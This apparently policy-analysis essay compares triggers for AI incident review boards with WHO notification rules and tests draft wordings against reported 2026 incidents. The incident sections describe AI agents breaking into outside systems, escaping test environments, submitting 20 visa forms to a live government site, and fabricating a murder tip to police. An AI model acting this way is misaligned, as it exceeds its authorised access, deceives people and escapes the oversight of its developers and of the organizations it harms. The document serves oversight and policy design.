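- *Diseases that always require an assessment.* These include cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. Many countries have frequent outbreaks of some of them, so a government reports an outbreak only if it passes the test below.
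- *Any other event of potential international concern.* This includes events with an unknown cause, and the same test applies.

The test has four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

The government must notify WHO if the answer to any two of the four yes-or-no questions is yes. That covers 11 of the 16 possible combinations of answers, so the rule leans towards reporting. It doesn't require a death, and one patient with an unfamiliar infection that could cross a border would be enough.

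A government should assess an urgent event within 48 hours and must notify WHO within 24 hours of finishing the assessment. If it is unsure, it can consult WHO in confidence. WHO can also take reports from other sources and ask the government to verify them, so a government cannot keep an event off WHO's agenda just by answering no.

AI incidents call for the same precaution, because developers aren't the only ones with information. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife, in which most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the American database and added details to another 7%. An AI board that heard only from developers would presumably also miss cases that victims, cloud providers or employees knew about.

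In *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?* (2011), Haustein and colleagues measured how consistently officials applied the test. They asked the offices responsible for notification in 193 countries to assess ten fictitious events, and compared the answers with those of an expert panel. About three-quarters replied. For the five events the experts considered notifiable, the median share of offices that agreed with them was 82%. For the other five it was only 51%, about what guessing would produce.

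Officials were thus much better at recognizing events they should report than at ruling out events they didn't need to report. For a first report, false alarms are the better kind of error, since they take up some of WHO's time, while a missed outbreak can lead to deaths. But even for the notifiable events, almost one office in five typically gave the wrong answer. The study probably also overstates how well the test works, because a fictitious outbreak doesn't threaten a country's tourism or exports. Haustein and colleagues recommended more guidance, more specific criteria and clearer definitions, which would make the broad part of the trigger more like a list.

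An AI developer answering similar questions about its own incident would have a financial reason to say no, so its errors might be in the opposite direction from those the study found.

WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", and this decision is separate from a notification to WHO. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. An emergency committee of outside experts advises the Director-General, who does not need its agreement. In July 2022, for example, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not reached a consensus.

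WHO can set a low threshold for being notified of an event and a high one for declaring an international emergency because the two decisions are separate. Similarly, the NTSB requires notice of more events than it must investigate.

One of critics' two main complaints about WHO's emergency declarations is that they come late. WHO learned of the Ebola outbreak in West Africa in March 2014 but did not declare an emergency until 8 August, by which time nearly 1,000 people had died. An independent panel under Barbara Stocking criticized the delay in 2015. In 2021 the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that WHO could have declared an emergency over COVID-19 on 22 January 2020, eight days before it did. But it also found that many governments did little in the weeks after the declaration, so an earlier one might not have changed much.

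The other complaint is that WHO must either declare an emergency or not, with no level in between. Because a declaration can lead other countries to restrict travel and trade, this gives decision-makers a reason to wait for more evidence, which helps to explain the delays. In January 2020 the emergency committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Governments amended the regulations in 2024, but they added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", instead of an intermediate one.

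More levels are not always better. During the 2009 influenza outbreak, critics objected that the top phase of WHO's six-phase pandemic scale reflected how widely the virus had spread and not how severe the illness was. Levels help when each one leads to a different action. A review board could have three: an order to preserve records, a short preliminary inquiry, and a full review. Keeping logs for a month is a small burden for a company, so the board could order it on limited evidence.

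### Rules and standards

Legal scholars have a general theory for choosing between lists and judgements. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor and economist, distinguished rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before anyone acts, for example by setting a speed limit of 55 miles an hour. If they instead write a standard, such as a ban on driving faster than is reasonable, a court does most of this work afterwards. In this sense, a concrete trigger is mostly a rule and a broad trigger is a standard.

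A rule costs more to write because lawmakers have to investigate the subject and settle the details in advance. A standard costs more to apply because a court or an official has to do that work in each case, and people who want to obey the law may have to pay for advice about what it means. Lawmakers write a rule once but officials may apply it thousands of times, so frequency decides which is cheaper. If W is the extra cost of writing the rule, S is the cost of applying the standard to one case, and R is the cost of applying the rule to one case, the rule is cheaper after N cases if:

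N × (S − R) > W

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a list takes 100 more staff-days to draft than a broad test, and that officials need half a day to check a case against the list but three days to judge it under the broad test. The list saves 2.5 days per case, so it makes up for the extra drafting time after 40 cases. A board with 40 reports a year would reach that point in one year, while a board that expected one event a decade would use less staff time with the broad test.

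The difference can shrink over time. If a board publishes its decisions and follows them, each decision makes the standard more specific and later cases easier to decide. A board that keeps its reasons secret loses this benefit.

The theory seems to favor broad triggers for AI catastrophes, which are rare, would probably be novel, and would do extreme harm. But each of these features affects the argument differently.

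Rare events favor standards over rules if the rule describes the whole catastrophe. But a rule about a failed barrier, such as an agent's unauthorized access to an outside system, would apply often enough to justify the work of writing it.

*Novel events* favor standards more strongly, because nobody can write a detailed rule for an event nobody has foreseen. SARS is the clearest example. But the first official to apply a standard to a new kind of event has no earlier decisions to follow, and may have to decide within days.

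*Very harmful events* make the number of cases much less important. The formula above counts the work of writing and applying the law but leaves out the harm from a wrong decision. Kaplow did consider how well each form of law guides behavior, so this is a limit of the simple frequency argument more than of his whole theory. If failing to review a warning sign could lead to a disaster, saving 100 days of drafting is trivial, and the better design is the one that misses fewer important cases. A list misses events that fall between its items, while an official using judgement can misunderstand an event or prefer to ignore it. Because the two designs fail for different reasons, using both can be worth the extra work.

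### What a missed case costs

An example with invented numbers shows how much a missed case can matter. Suppose a board receives 40 reports a year and needs three staff-days to judge each one properly. It can judge every report, or it can screen all 40 at half a staff-day each and judge only the ten that look most important.

| | Judge every report | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | None | 40 × 0.5 = 20 days |
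| Judging | 40 × 3 = 120 days | 10 × 3 = 30 days |
| Total | 120 days | 50 days |

Screening saves 70 staff-days a year, which a small board could spend on actual investigations.

Suppose that the screener discards a report about an agent that briefly reached an outside system and did no damage. The developer never finds the fault, and six months later the same fault leads to a serious break-in that takes 200 staff-days to investigate. The total for that year rises from 50 staff-days to 250, which is more than twice the time needed to judge every report and doesn't account for the harm to the victims.

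The board can't know in advance whether it will lose such a case, so it has to consider the probability. Screening saves 70 days, so it stops being worthwhile when the yearly chance of losing an important case, multiplied by the resulting harm measured in days, exceeds 70. If the harm is 200 days, screening is worthwhile as long as the chance is below 35%. If counting the harm to victims raises the total to 7,000 days, the chance must be below 1%, and no board could be that sure of its screeners.

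The study of health officials suggests that officials who judged every report would also miss some cases. The relevant figure is therefore how much screening raises the chance of a miss. That increase could be small if tired officials who judge 40 reports in full make more mistakes than officials who judge ten.

Having a second reader check the 30 discarded reports would take another 15 days of work, bringing the total to 65. If a lost case is counted as equal to 7,000 days of work and the second reader caught half of the important cases that the first had missed, the check would be worthwhile even if the original chance of a loss were only 0.5% a year. A second reader from outside the board's usual staff would probably catch more, since colleagues tend to share assumptions about what is important.

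How a mixed trigger uses its list also matters. A board that discards every report that isn't on the list will lose the novel cases, whereas the Health Regulations use their list only to let cases in. In the example, suppose that ten of the 40 reports are on the list and go straight to review. Checking the list would take 20 days and judging the other 30 reports in full would take 90, for a total of 110, which saves hardly anything. But if the board first asked a short set of questions about those 30, at one day each, and then fully judged the four that passed, the total would be 20 + 30 + 12 = 62 days. That is close to the time screening takes, and no report would be discarded only because its subject was missing from a list.

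### Choosing a design

The best argument for a list is still that it resists political pressure, because its drafters write it before they know whose incident it will apply to. This matters even more when a company has to apply the trigger to itself.

The best argument for letting officials use their judgement is that the most important incident may be the first of its kind, which a list may not cover. A legislature may take years to update the list, while an official with a broad trigger can act the same day. A company also gains nothing by keeping its damage estimate just below a threshold if an official can open a review anyway.

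A mixed trigger keeps most of the advantages of a broad trigger and a list, but officials may treat the list as complete and give unlisted events little attention. Courts can encourage this, because judges often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the listed items. If a mandate listed three kinds of intrusion and then "any other serious incident", a developer could argue that only intrusions counted. The drafter can prevent this by putting the general test in a separate clause and stating that the list doesn't limit it.

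| Design | Conditions in which it does better | Conditions in which it does worse |
|---|---|---|
| List | Similar events recur, outsiders can check the facts, and the person applying it has an interest in the answer | The technology changes faster than anyone can amend the list |
| Judgement | Events are rare and unlike one another, and an independent decision-maker can see the evidence | The decision-maker answers to someone whom a review could embarrass, or can simply not decide |
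| Mixed | Some dangers are familiar and others are not, and the body has staff to consider unlisted events | The body is so short of staff that it never gets beyond the list |

AI incidents mostly fit the conditions for a mixed trigger. Agents had gained unauthorized access several times by late 2026, so drafters know enough to list it. They know much less about what more capable models might do. The developer usually holds most of the evidence and has the strongest interest in avoiding a review, so the trigger should leave as little as possible to its judgment.

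A mandate can therefore combine a list with a broad test. The developer would report every listed event without deciding how serious it was. The board would automatically review the gravest of these and apply the broad test to everything else, including events it learned about from victims or the press. To keep the board from ignoring an awkward case, the mandate could let a minority of board members, perhaps a third, demand a written decision within two weeks. The full board could still refuse to open a review, but would have to publish its reasons.

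## Testing a draft trigger against the incidents of 2026

A drafter can check a trigger before adopting it by applying it to events that have already happened. The check has four steps:

1. Gather past cases, including some that should not open a review.
2. Decide which of them deserved one.
3. Apply each candidate wording to every case.
4. Count the misses (cases that deserved a review but fall outside the wording) and the false alarms (cases that didn't deserve one but fall inside it).

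The second step has to come before the third, because a drafter who applies the wording first will be tempted to decide that whatever it left out was unimportant. It also helps if two people apply the wordings separately, because a developer's lawyers could probably dispute any case on which the two disagree.

### Six incidents and two controls

| Incident | Date in 2026 | Reported harm | Time to disclosure | Who found it |
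|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July | Access to internal datasets and credentials | Days | Hugging Face |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | Break-in to a government statistics portal | 83 days to the agency, 97 to the public | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | Three organizations breached, with malicious code running on 15 systems | Up to about four months | Anthropic |
| Google's Gemini | Second half of the year | Entry into three companies' systems | Not established | Not established |
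| Meta's test | By early August | Unauthorized access to outside systems | Not established | Meta |
| Visa forms | May and August | 20 incomplete applications on a live government site | About five months for the first, two for the rest | Anthropic |

Anthropic's Claude models breached three organizations during tests that the company had misconfigured, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). Anthropic disclosed the breaches on 30 July, and Constantin reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident at about the same time.

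In the visa case, Anthropic had asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it, as Hoefer describes. The department processed none of the applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation of how it found most such cases. In July, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, and it later extended the review to other tests in which a model could have reached the internet.

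Sources disagree on the dates of the visa applications. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places one in May 2026 and 19 in August 2026, while PJ Media dates the 19 to August 2025. If PJ Media is right, those 19 were disclosed 14 months after they were made. They would also predate California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, so the law could not have applied to them whatever its wording.

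Much less is clear about the Gemini case. Johnson names Google among the developers whose models carried out hacks in the six months before a House hearing on 2 December, but doesn't say when the hack happened, what damage it did or how anyone found out. A drafter should leave those entries in the table blank and treat any answer that depends on them as doubtful.

Hugging Face is the only victim known to have caught the intruder itself. The developer found all the other incidents whose finder is known, sometimes months later. A board that relied on victims' reports might have heard promptly about only one incident in six.

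The two controls are events that should not open a review of catastrophic risk. One is an invented but ordinary case of a company's chatbot wrongly telling a customer that a ticket is refundable. The other is the November 2026 outage of Outlook, Microsoft's email service, which is a control only if AI did not cause it and otherwise belongs in the other group.

### Deciding which cases deserved a review

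A full investigation of all six incidents would be excessive, so the test is whether each deserved at least a short preliminary inquiry. An incident deserved one if an AI system acted on somebody else's computers in a way nobody intended and its developer's controls failed to prevent it.

The five intrusions easily meet this standard, but the visa forms are harder to judge. Anthropic said the cases in this group had "minimal real-world impact", and anyone can open the form. But the White House's Super Intelligence Force, the task force that oversees AI safety, described the events as "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa forms also prompted the task force's first action. A model sent forms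 to a live government site in two separate months before its developer noticed, which seems enough to justify a few days of questions.

### Applying four wordings

Three of the wordings come from earlier sections: SB 53's "critical safety incident", the EU's "serious incident", and the list in Representative Moran's bill. All three were written as reporting duties, but the test treats each as if it opened a review. It also assumes that each text covers the model and country concerned, so the results depend only on the trigger's wording. The test leaves out the capability items on Moran's list because they could apply to a model that had never been involved in an incident.

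The fourth wording is a mixed test modelled on the International Health Regulations. A death caused by an AI system, or the theft of a leading model's weights, would always open a review. Any other incident involving an AI system would open one if the answer to at least two of these questions was yes:

1. Is the harm serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that the same fault will affect other organizations?
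4. Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict the system's use?

In the table below, "arguable" means that lawyers could reasonably disagree about the wording or that a decisive fact is missing.

| Case | SB 53 | EU | Moran's list | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | No: official finding | Arguable: possible harm to property or exposure of personal data | Yes: unauthorized access outside the test | Yes: unexpected, and could recur elsewhere |
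| Medicare portal | No: no known injury or deception | No: no serious harm reported | Yes: unauthorized access during a research task | Yes: unexpected, and could recur elsewhere |
| Anthropic's breaches | No: no known injury | Arguable: code on 15 systems may be serious harm to property | Arguable: the exception for tests might apply | Yes: unexpected, and affected three organizations |
| Gemini | No: no known injury | Arguable: extent of damage unclear | Arguable: the exception for tests might apply | Arguable: could recur, but perhaps no longer unexpected |
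| Meta's test | No: no known injury | Arguable: extent of damage unclear | Arguable: the exception for tests might apply | Arguable: could recur, but perhaps no longer unexpected |
| Visa forms | No: no injury | No: nobody processed the forms | Arguable: the form was public, but the model was not meant to use it | Yes: unexpected, and could recur elsewhere |
| Refund chatbot | No: a small loss | Arguable: EU law treats consumer protection as part of fundamental rights | No: no listed conduct | Arguable: could recur, and the company may not have expected it |
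| Outlook outage | No, without an AI cause | No, without an AI cause | No, without an AI cause | Arguable: serious and unexpected, and AI's role may be unclear at first |

Only one answer rests on an official determination, California's on the Hugging Face incident. Mission Local reports that SB 53 didn't cover Anthropic's and Meta's incidents either, but that is a journalist's conclusion. The other answers are unofficial readings made for this test.

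### Counting the results

The count depends on who decides the doubtful cases. A developer applying the trigger to itself would probably decide that an "arguable" case doesn't meet it, while a cautious official would decide that it does, so the table gives a range for each wording.

| Wording | Misses out of six | False alarms out of two |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 6 | 0 |
| EU | 2 to 6 | 0 to 1 |
| Moran's list | 0 to 4 | 0 |
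| Mixed test | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

**SB 53** produces no false alarms because none of the eight cases meets its threshold. But if no incident meets the threshold, an official who receives no reports also can't tell whether developers are obeying the law or ignoring it. At the August hearing on the Hugging Face incident, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

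A defender of SB 53 could reject the scoring and argue that only deaths or enormous damage justify a review of catastrophic risk. By that standard, none of the six incidents deserved a review, and SB 53 gets all eight cases right. The test cannot settle whether a board should study warning signs or wait for serious harm. But if a board's purpose is prevention, a trigger that excludes every intrusion of 2026 is hard to defend.

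Under **the EU's definition**, whether an incident qualifies depends on the damage it caused, which investigators may need weeks to establish. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether the intruders had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. A board using this definition might have to do much of its investigation before it knew whether it had the authority to investigate.

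**Moran's list** does better because it covers attempts to gain unauthorized access, whether or not they cause harm. Its main weakness is the exception for behavior that comes solely from a test designed to produce it. The exception fits the Medicare case badly, since PM&C describes the model's task as internet research. Anthropic would have a stronger argument because its models were taking cybersecurity tests. If a misconfigured test led a model to a real target, the model may have been doing its assigned task. The exception's other conditions in the House of Representatives text could still defeat that argument.

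**The mixed test** has the fewest misses, but its second question will become less useful over time. In August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said the attack had felt "very weird and unprecedented", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. By November, an OpenAI spokesperson called such behavior a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". If intrusions become common, a developer could call the next one neither unusual nor unexpected, even though repeated intrusions are a reason for more concern. The question is also too easy to satisfy. Almost any large outage is unexpected, and so is a chatbot that invents a refund policy. Health officials had similar trouble ruling out events under the original test.

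If every doubtful case counts as an error, Moran's list and the mixed test have four errors each. The mixed test is the better starting point because missing a warning can do far more harm than opening an unnecessary preliminary inquiry. But this ranking could change if the visa forms belonged with the controls, because the mixed test would then have up to five errors, while Moran's list would still have at most four.

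### Redrafting the mixed test

The redraft adds two kinds of conduct to the list, so a board doesn't have to debate whether an intrusion is unusual. It also requires some reason to believe that AI contributed to the event, which deals with the Outlook outage. Finally, it replaces the question about unexpected events with one about what the system had been told to do.

The drafter can borrow a definition for the new question from the voluntary guidance that three federal agencies published in October. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the measures meant to limit its task or preserve human oversight. An incident can meet this definition even if it affects nobody outside the developer.

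The redrafted trigger reads:

*The board must open at least a preliminary inquiry if it has reason to believe that any of these events has occurred, whether or not it caused harm and whatever the purpose of any test:*

- *An AI system caused a person's death.*
- *Somebody stole the weights of a leading AI model.*
- *An AI system entered another organization's computers without permission and without anyone intending it to.*
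- *An AI system acted outside a test or practice environment in which its developer meant to keep it.*

*The board must also open an inquiry if it has reason to believe that an AI system contributed to any other event, and the answer to at least two of these questions is yes:*

1. *Is the harm serious?*
2. *Did the system take a significant action that nobody had instructed it to take?*
3. *Is there a significant risk that the same fault will affect other organizations?*
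4. *Is there a significant risk that governments will restrict the system's use?*

*The list does not limit the events to which the questions apply.*

The words "without anyone intending it to" keep ordinary crime off the list. Without them, the board would have to open an inquiry whenever a criminal used an AI tool to break into a company. The board could still take up the worst of those cases under the four questions. The quoted words also cover a misconfigured test, because Anthropic did not intend its models to enter real organizations, however the models understood their instructions.

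The redraft has no misses and no false alarms on the same eight cases. The five intrusions meet the item on entering another organization's computers, and the visa forms meet the item on leaving a practice environment. The refund chatbot answered the question the customer asked, so it could get a yes only on risk to other organizations, and one yes is not enough. The Outlook outage falls outside the trigger unless evidence of an AI cause emerges, and then the board would have to consider the four questions.

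### Trying cases the drafter did not use

The perfect score is weak evidence, because each change corrects an error that the first run had already exposed. The redraft also shares an assumption with the standard for choosing deserving cases, since both give weight to an AI system acting where nobody meant it to. Other incidents provide a slightly harder test:

- **A German website.** Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked the site in May. This meets the item on entering another organization's computers.
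- **A post on GitHub.** In July OpenAI disclosed that a model had left its isolated test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This meets the item on leaving a test.
- **A false murder tip.** During a test on 18 July, an Anthropic model sent an invented tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. A spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.
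- **An escape that a researcher asked for.** An early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, got out of a closed-off test system in April and sent back a message, as a researcher had dared it to do. KQED reports that it didn't stop there and went on to reach the wider internet.

The false tip shows why the questions are needed as well as the list. Anthropic deliberately allows internet access in some tests, and if this was one of them, the model did not leave its intended environment. But the model took a significant action that nobody appears to have requested when it invented a witness account and submitted it, and the same fault could affect other organizations, so the answers to two of the questions are yes. Moran's near-miss clause mentions the conduct of a third party, which could describe the spam filter, but the clause also requires a serious risk to public safety, which a single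 false tip would probably not pose.

The Mythos case shows that the trigger is still unclear about what counts as part of a test. The researcher wanted the model to leave its isolated system, so the message was part of the test, but the wider internet access apparently was not. The trigger could say that a test includes only the actions its designers requested. The drafter should then check the new wording against fresh cases, because correcting it again using the same incidents would fit it even more closely to them.

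None of these cases shows how many inquiries the trigger would open. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, more than it had disclosed publicly. If all of these events qualified and each preliminary inquiry took five staff-days (an invented figure), one company would generate more than 400 staff-days of work. The total could be lower, because some of the events may never have gone beyond the test environment and the board could combine related ones into a single inquiry. Even so, a drafter should ask for the full list of events before promising to examine every escape.

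The allegation also shows how small and selective the sample is. Two of the six incidents involve OpenAI, which allegedly had more than 80 losses of control. Developers chose to disclose most of the six, and they may have withheld the most embarrassing incidents. KQED pointed out in July that other developers' silence didn't mean they had had no similar incidents. A board that could require developers to hand over internal incident logs would have a much better set of cases to test a trigger against.

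Nearly all the cases involve cybersecurity, so they provide little evidence of how the trigger would work for other dangers. Suppose a released model gives someone expert help with a biological weapon, and the police arrest that person before anyone is hurt. Nothing on the list applies, because nobody has died and the model has not escaped or entered anyone's computers. The board would have to open an inquiry only if it found a significant risk both that the same fault would affect other organizations and that governments would restrict the model. Because that is an indirect way to reach such a serious case, the drafter should either list it separately or get advice from biosecurity specialists before adopting the trigger.

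The test also relies on facts that took months to emerge. On the day an email service fails, or an unfamiliar program appears on a company's servers, nobody may know whether AI was involved. A drafter can make the test more realistic by first giving the people who apply the wording only what the developer or victim knew that day, then adding the later facts and counting how many answers change.

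## Mandates to assess catastrophic risks before anything has happened

Most of the triggers tested above require an incident, so a mandate to assess risks in advance has to set the body's scope in other ways. It defines how bad an outcome must be for the body to consider it, excludes whole subjects, and sets a reporting cycle in place of a trigger.

A body that assesses risks in advance can take up cases that are poorly suited to an incident board. For example, the redrafted trigger barely covered a case in which someone gets a model's help with a biological weapon and is arrested before anyone is hurt. An assessor could have studied the model's ability to give that help before anyone used it.

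An investigator can often check a finding against logs and witnesses, but an assessor has to estimate how likely an outcome is and how much harm it would do. Competent scientists may disagree about both estimates, so the mandate should specify how the body will report disagreement.

Four existing or proposed mandates answer the basic questions differently:

| Mandate | Definition of "catastrophic" | What it leaves out | Who can ask for an urgent report | Confidential information |
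|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | None | Military AI | Only the panel decides | Only what others volunteer |
| International AI Safety Report | No fixed threshold | AI built for one narrow purpose | No formal route, though its writers have issued updates | Only what others volunteer |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act | Significant harm or setback to civilization at the global scale | Smaller disasters, and probably slow harms | Nobody | Some government information, but no new power over companies |
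| Senator Warner's Risk Board | None; the bill refers to "serious risk" | No express exclusion | Nobody; the board sets its own timetable | Classified threat information, but no power over companies |

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They must produce an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". For example, they can explain how a missing safeguard raises a risk, but they cannot tell governments to require that safeguard. This makes it easier for a government that opposes regulation to accept the science, but it leaves policy choices to readers who may lack the expertise to make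 them.

The exclusion of military AI became stricter during the negotiations. In June 2025, the second revision of the UN General Assembly's draft resolution merely described an earlier agreement, the Global Digital Compact, as dealing with the non-military domain. The third revision stated that the resolution itself did not address military uses. By 17 July, the fourth revision had extended the limit to the panel's activities, and the final text kept it.

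The resolution gives no reason for the military exclusion. Military powers presumably did not want an international panel examining their weapons. UN General Assembly records show that the resolution passed without a vote, and a text that allowed such examination might not have. But the exclusion keeps the panel from assessing some of the gravest risks, such as an AI error in a nuclear warning system. It is also hard to apply to a model that both companies and armies use. A drafter could limit the exclusion to military operations and state that a civilian model stays in scope even if armed forces buy it.

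The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first assessment, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The report covers seven domains, from AI science and the economy to human rights and child safety. The panel plans to publish its next annual report in May 2027.

The resolution also lets the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI issue thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", and the panel has used this power to report urgently. On 21 September it released a brief on the Hugging Face breach, 26 days after METR and Redwood published their findings. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The brief also separates what the incident showed from what more capable agents might do later, so readers can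 accept its account of the incident even if they dispute its claims about future agents.

Nobody outside the panel has a formal right to request a brief. A government worried about a particular model could ask for one, but the panel could decline without giving a reason. It would be simple to add a right for a set number of governments to request a brief and receive a written reply.

The panel may consult outside experts informally, but it cannot demand anyone's records. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the brief described about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Those figures match METR's, so the panel probably relied on an investigation whose scope OpenAI had helped to set.

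Under the resolution, the General Assembly "may" decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference during a review at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. The resolution doesn't specify what happens if the Assembly makes no decision. A mandate with a review date should also state whether the body continues or closes by default.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, also chairs the report. The first full edition came out in January 2025.

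The report covers only general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many tasks, such as those behind chatbots and agents. It excludes software that only reads X-rays or sorts job applications. The argument for this restriction is that general-purpose models have advanced fastest and are the least well understood. The 2026 edition narrowed the scope further to emerging risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the UN panel's work.

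This limit depends on the type of technology, not the size of the harm. It therefore covers some modest harms from chatbots but could exclude a grave danger from a specialized system. Protein-design models are a difficult case because they are not general-purpose but could matter for biological weapons. A drafter who adopts this limit should name any specialized systems that remain in scope.

The report has no statute behind it, so its writers cannot compel a company to provide anything. They also make no policy recommendations. To keep up with the field, they have published shorter updates between editions, including two in late 2025.

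### The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act

The American Act of 2022 is about global catastrophes from any source. US Code's *Domestic Security* contains its definitions, which use two very different scales:

- An **existential risk** is the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.
- A **global catastrophic risk** is the chance of something happening that is serious enough to do significant harm to civilization worldwide, or to set it back.
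- A **catastrophic incident** is a disaster that causes extraordinary casualties or damage, mass evacuations, or severe disruption in an area.

The last definition applies to emergency planning. An AI-driven attack that closed one region's hospitals could be a catastrophic incident under the Act without being a global catastrophic risk. The threshold for a global catastrophic risk is also far higher than the one in SB 53.

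The Act covers AI through a list of example threats: pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, sudden climate change, and "intentional or accidental threats arising from the use and development of emerging technologies". This wording should still apply as technology changes, and the word "development" extends it to accidents with unreleased models. But because the Act doesn't name AI, the government could arguably satisfy it with a report on some other new technology.

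The Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to report to Congress. According to a later part of the US Code, each report must include:

- estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- an analysis of each of the most worrying threats
- a comprehensive list of possible threats, even very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall significantly over the next ten years
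- an explanation of what limits the assessment, and what research, resources or legal authority would help
- recommendations for legislation, where appropriate

Unlike the UN panel, the Secretary can recommend laws. The Secretary must coordinate with senior officials from more than a dozen parts of government, including the Defense Department and the FBI, so some secret information could inform the assessment. But the Act gives the Secretary no new authority except to coordinate and facilitate the assessments and reports it requires, so an AI company could refuse to discuss an unreleased model.

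The first report was due by 23 December 2023. Pielke's *Global Existential Risks* (2024) dates its publication to around the end of October 2024, roughly ten months late. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) at RAND, a research organization, assessed six threats and hazards, including AI, and judged that the overall risk was increasing. The report's table of contents lists a chapter on the meaning of catastrophic and existential risk, with a section on differing interpretations of human extinction. Congress had already defined both terms, but their meaning evidently still needed discussion.

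The Act's ten-year reporting cycle is its main weakness for AI. The next report is due in December 2033, but the Hugging Face breach happened less than two years after the first report came out. The Secretary could publish another assessment sooner, and the White House task force has commissioned a separate risk report, but the Act doesn't require an early update. As introduced, the US Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022) would have established an interagency committee on these risks. The committee could have reconvened when the evidence changed, but Congress left it out of the final law.

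A long interval between assessments is reasonable for asteroids, whose danger changes little in a decade. A mandate that covers several threats can set a separate interval for each. It can also require a new assessment whenever a third of the members conclude that new evidence has undermined a main finding.

### Senator Warner's Risk Board

Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, announced a package of AI bills on 21 July 2026 (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation*, 2026). OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach on the same day, so the drafters almost certainly wrote the bills without knowing about it. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (US Senate, 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

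The board would design a technical evaluation process to determine which capabilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It would also write best practices on cybersecurity, risks from developers' own staff, publishing technical details about models, and funding for safety research. It would have to reassess this work "periodically", but the bill sets no interval. Despite its name, the board would not have to report how large any risk is.

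*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the bill defines a frontier model by its capabilities instead of a fixed amount of computing power. This definition could cover a small but dangerous model that a computing threshold would miss. But the board would in effect decide through its evaluations which companies the law covers, and developers could not be sure whether they had to comply until it finished the first ones.

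**Membership.** The heads of NIST, the Commerce Department, the Treasury, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) would each choose at least one member. The Secretary of Commerce would add experts from outside government, including some who work for AI developers. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once. The bill joins the categories of outside expert with "and", so read literally, it requires people who are both affiliated and not affiliated with a developer. The drafters surely meant a mixture, and changing "and" to "or" would fix the error.

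Every member would need a top-secret clearance. Anyone who failed to get one, or whom the Secretary barred from classified information, would lose their seat. This rule protects secrets but also gives the Secretary a way to remove a critic early in a term. Requiring written reasons and allowing an appeal to someone outside the department would reduce that risk.

The Director of National Intelligence would have to give the board relevant cybersecurity threat information, including classified material, and the board could meet in private to discuss it. But the board could not compel a company to provide evidence. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release, but the bill doesn't give the board the same access. The people who design the evaluations might therefore never see how a real model performs on them unless the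 NSA shared its results.

The 21-day rule would also do little about models that a company keeps for internal use, such as the unreleased model in the Medicare breach. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists the bill, S.5061, as introduced.

### How broad the scope should be

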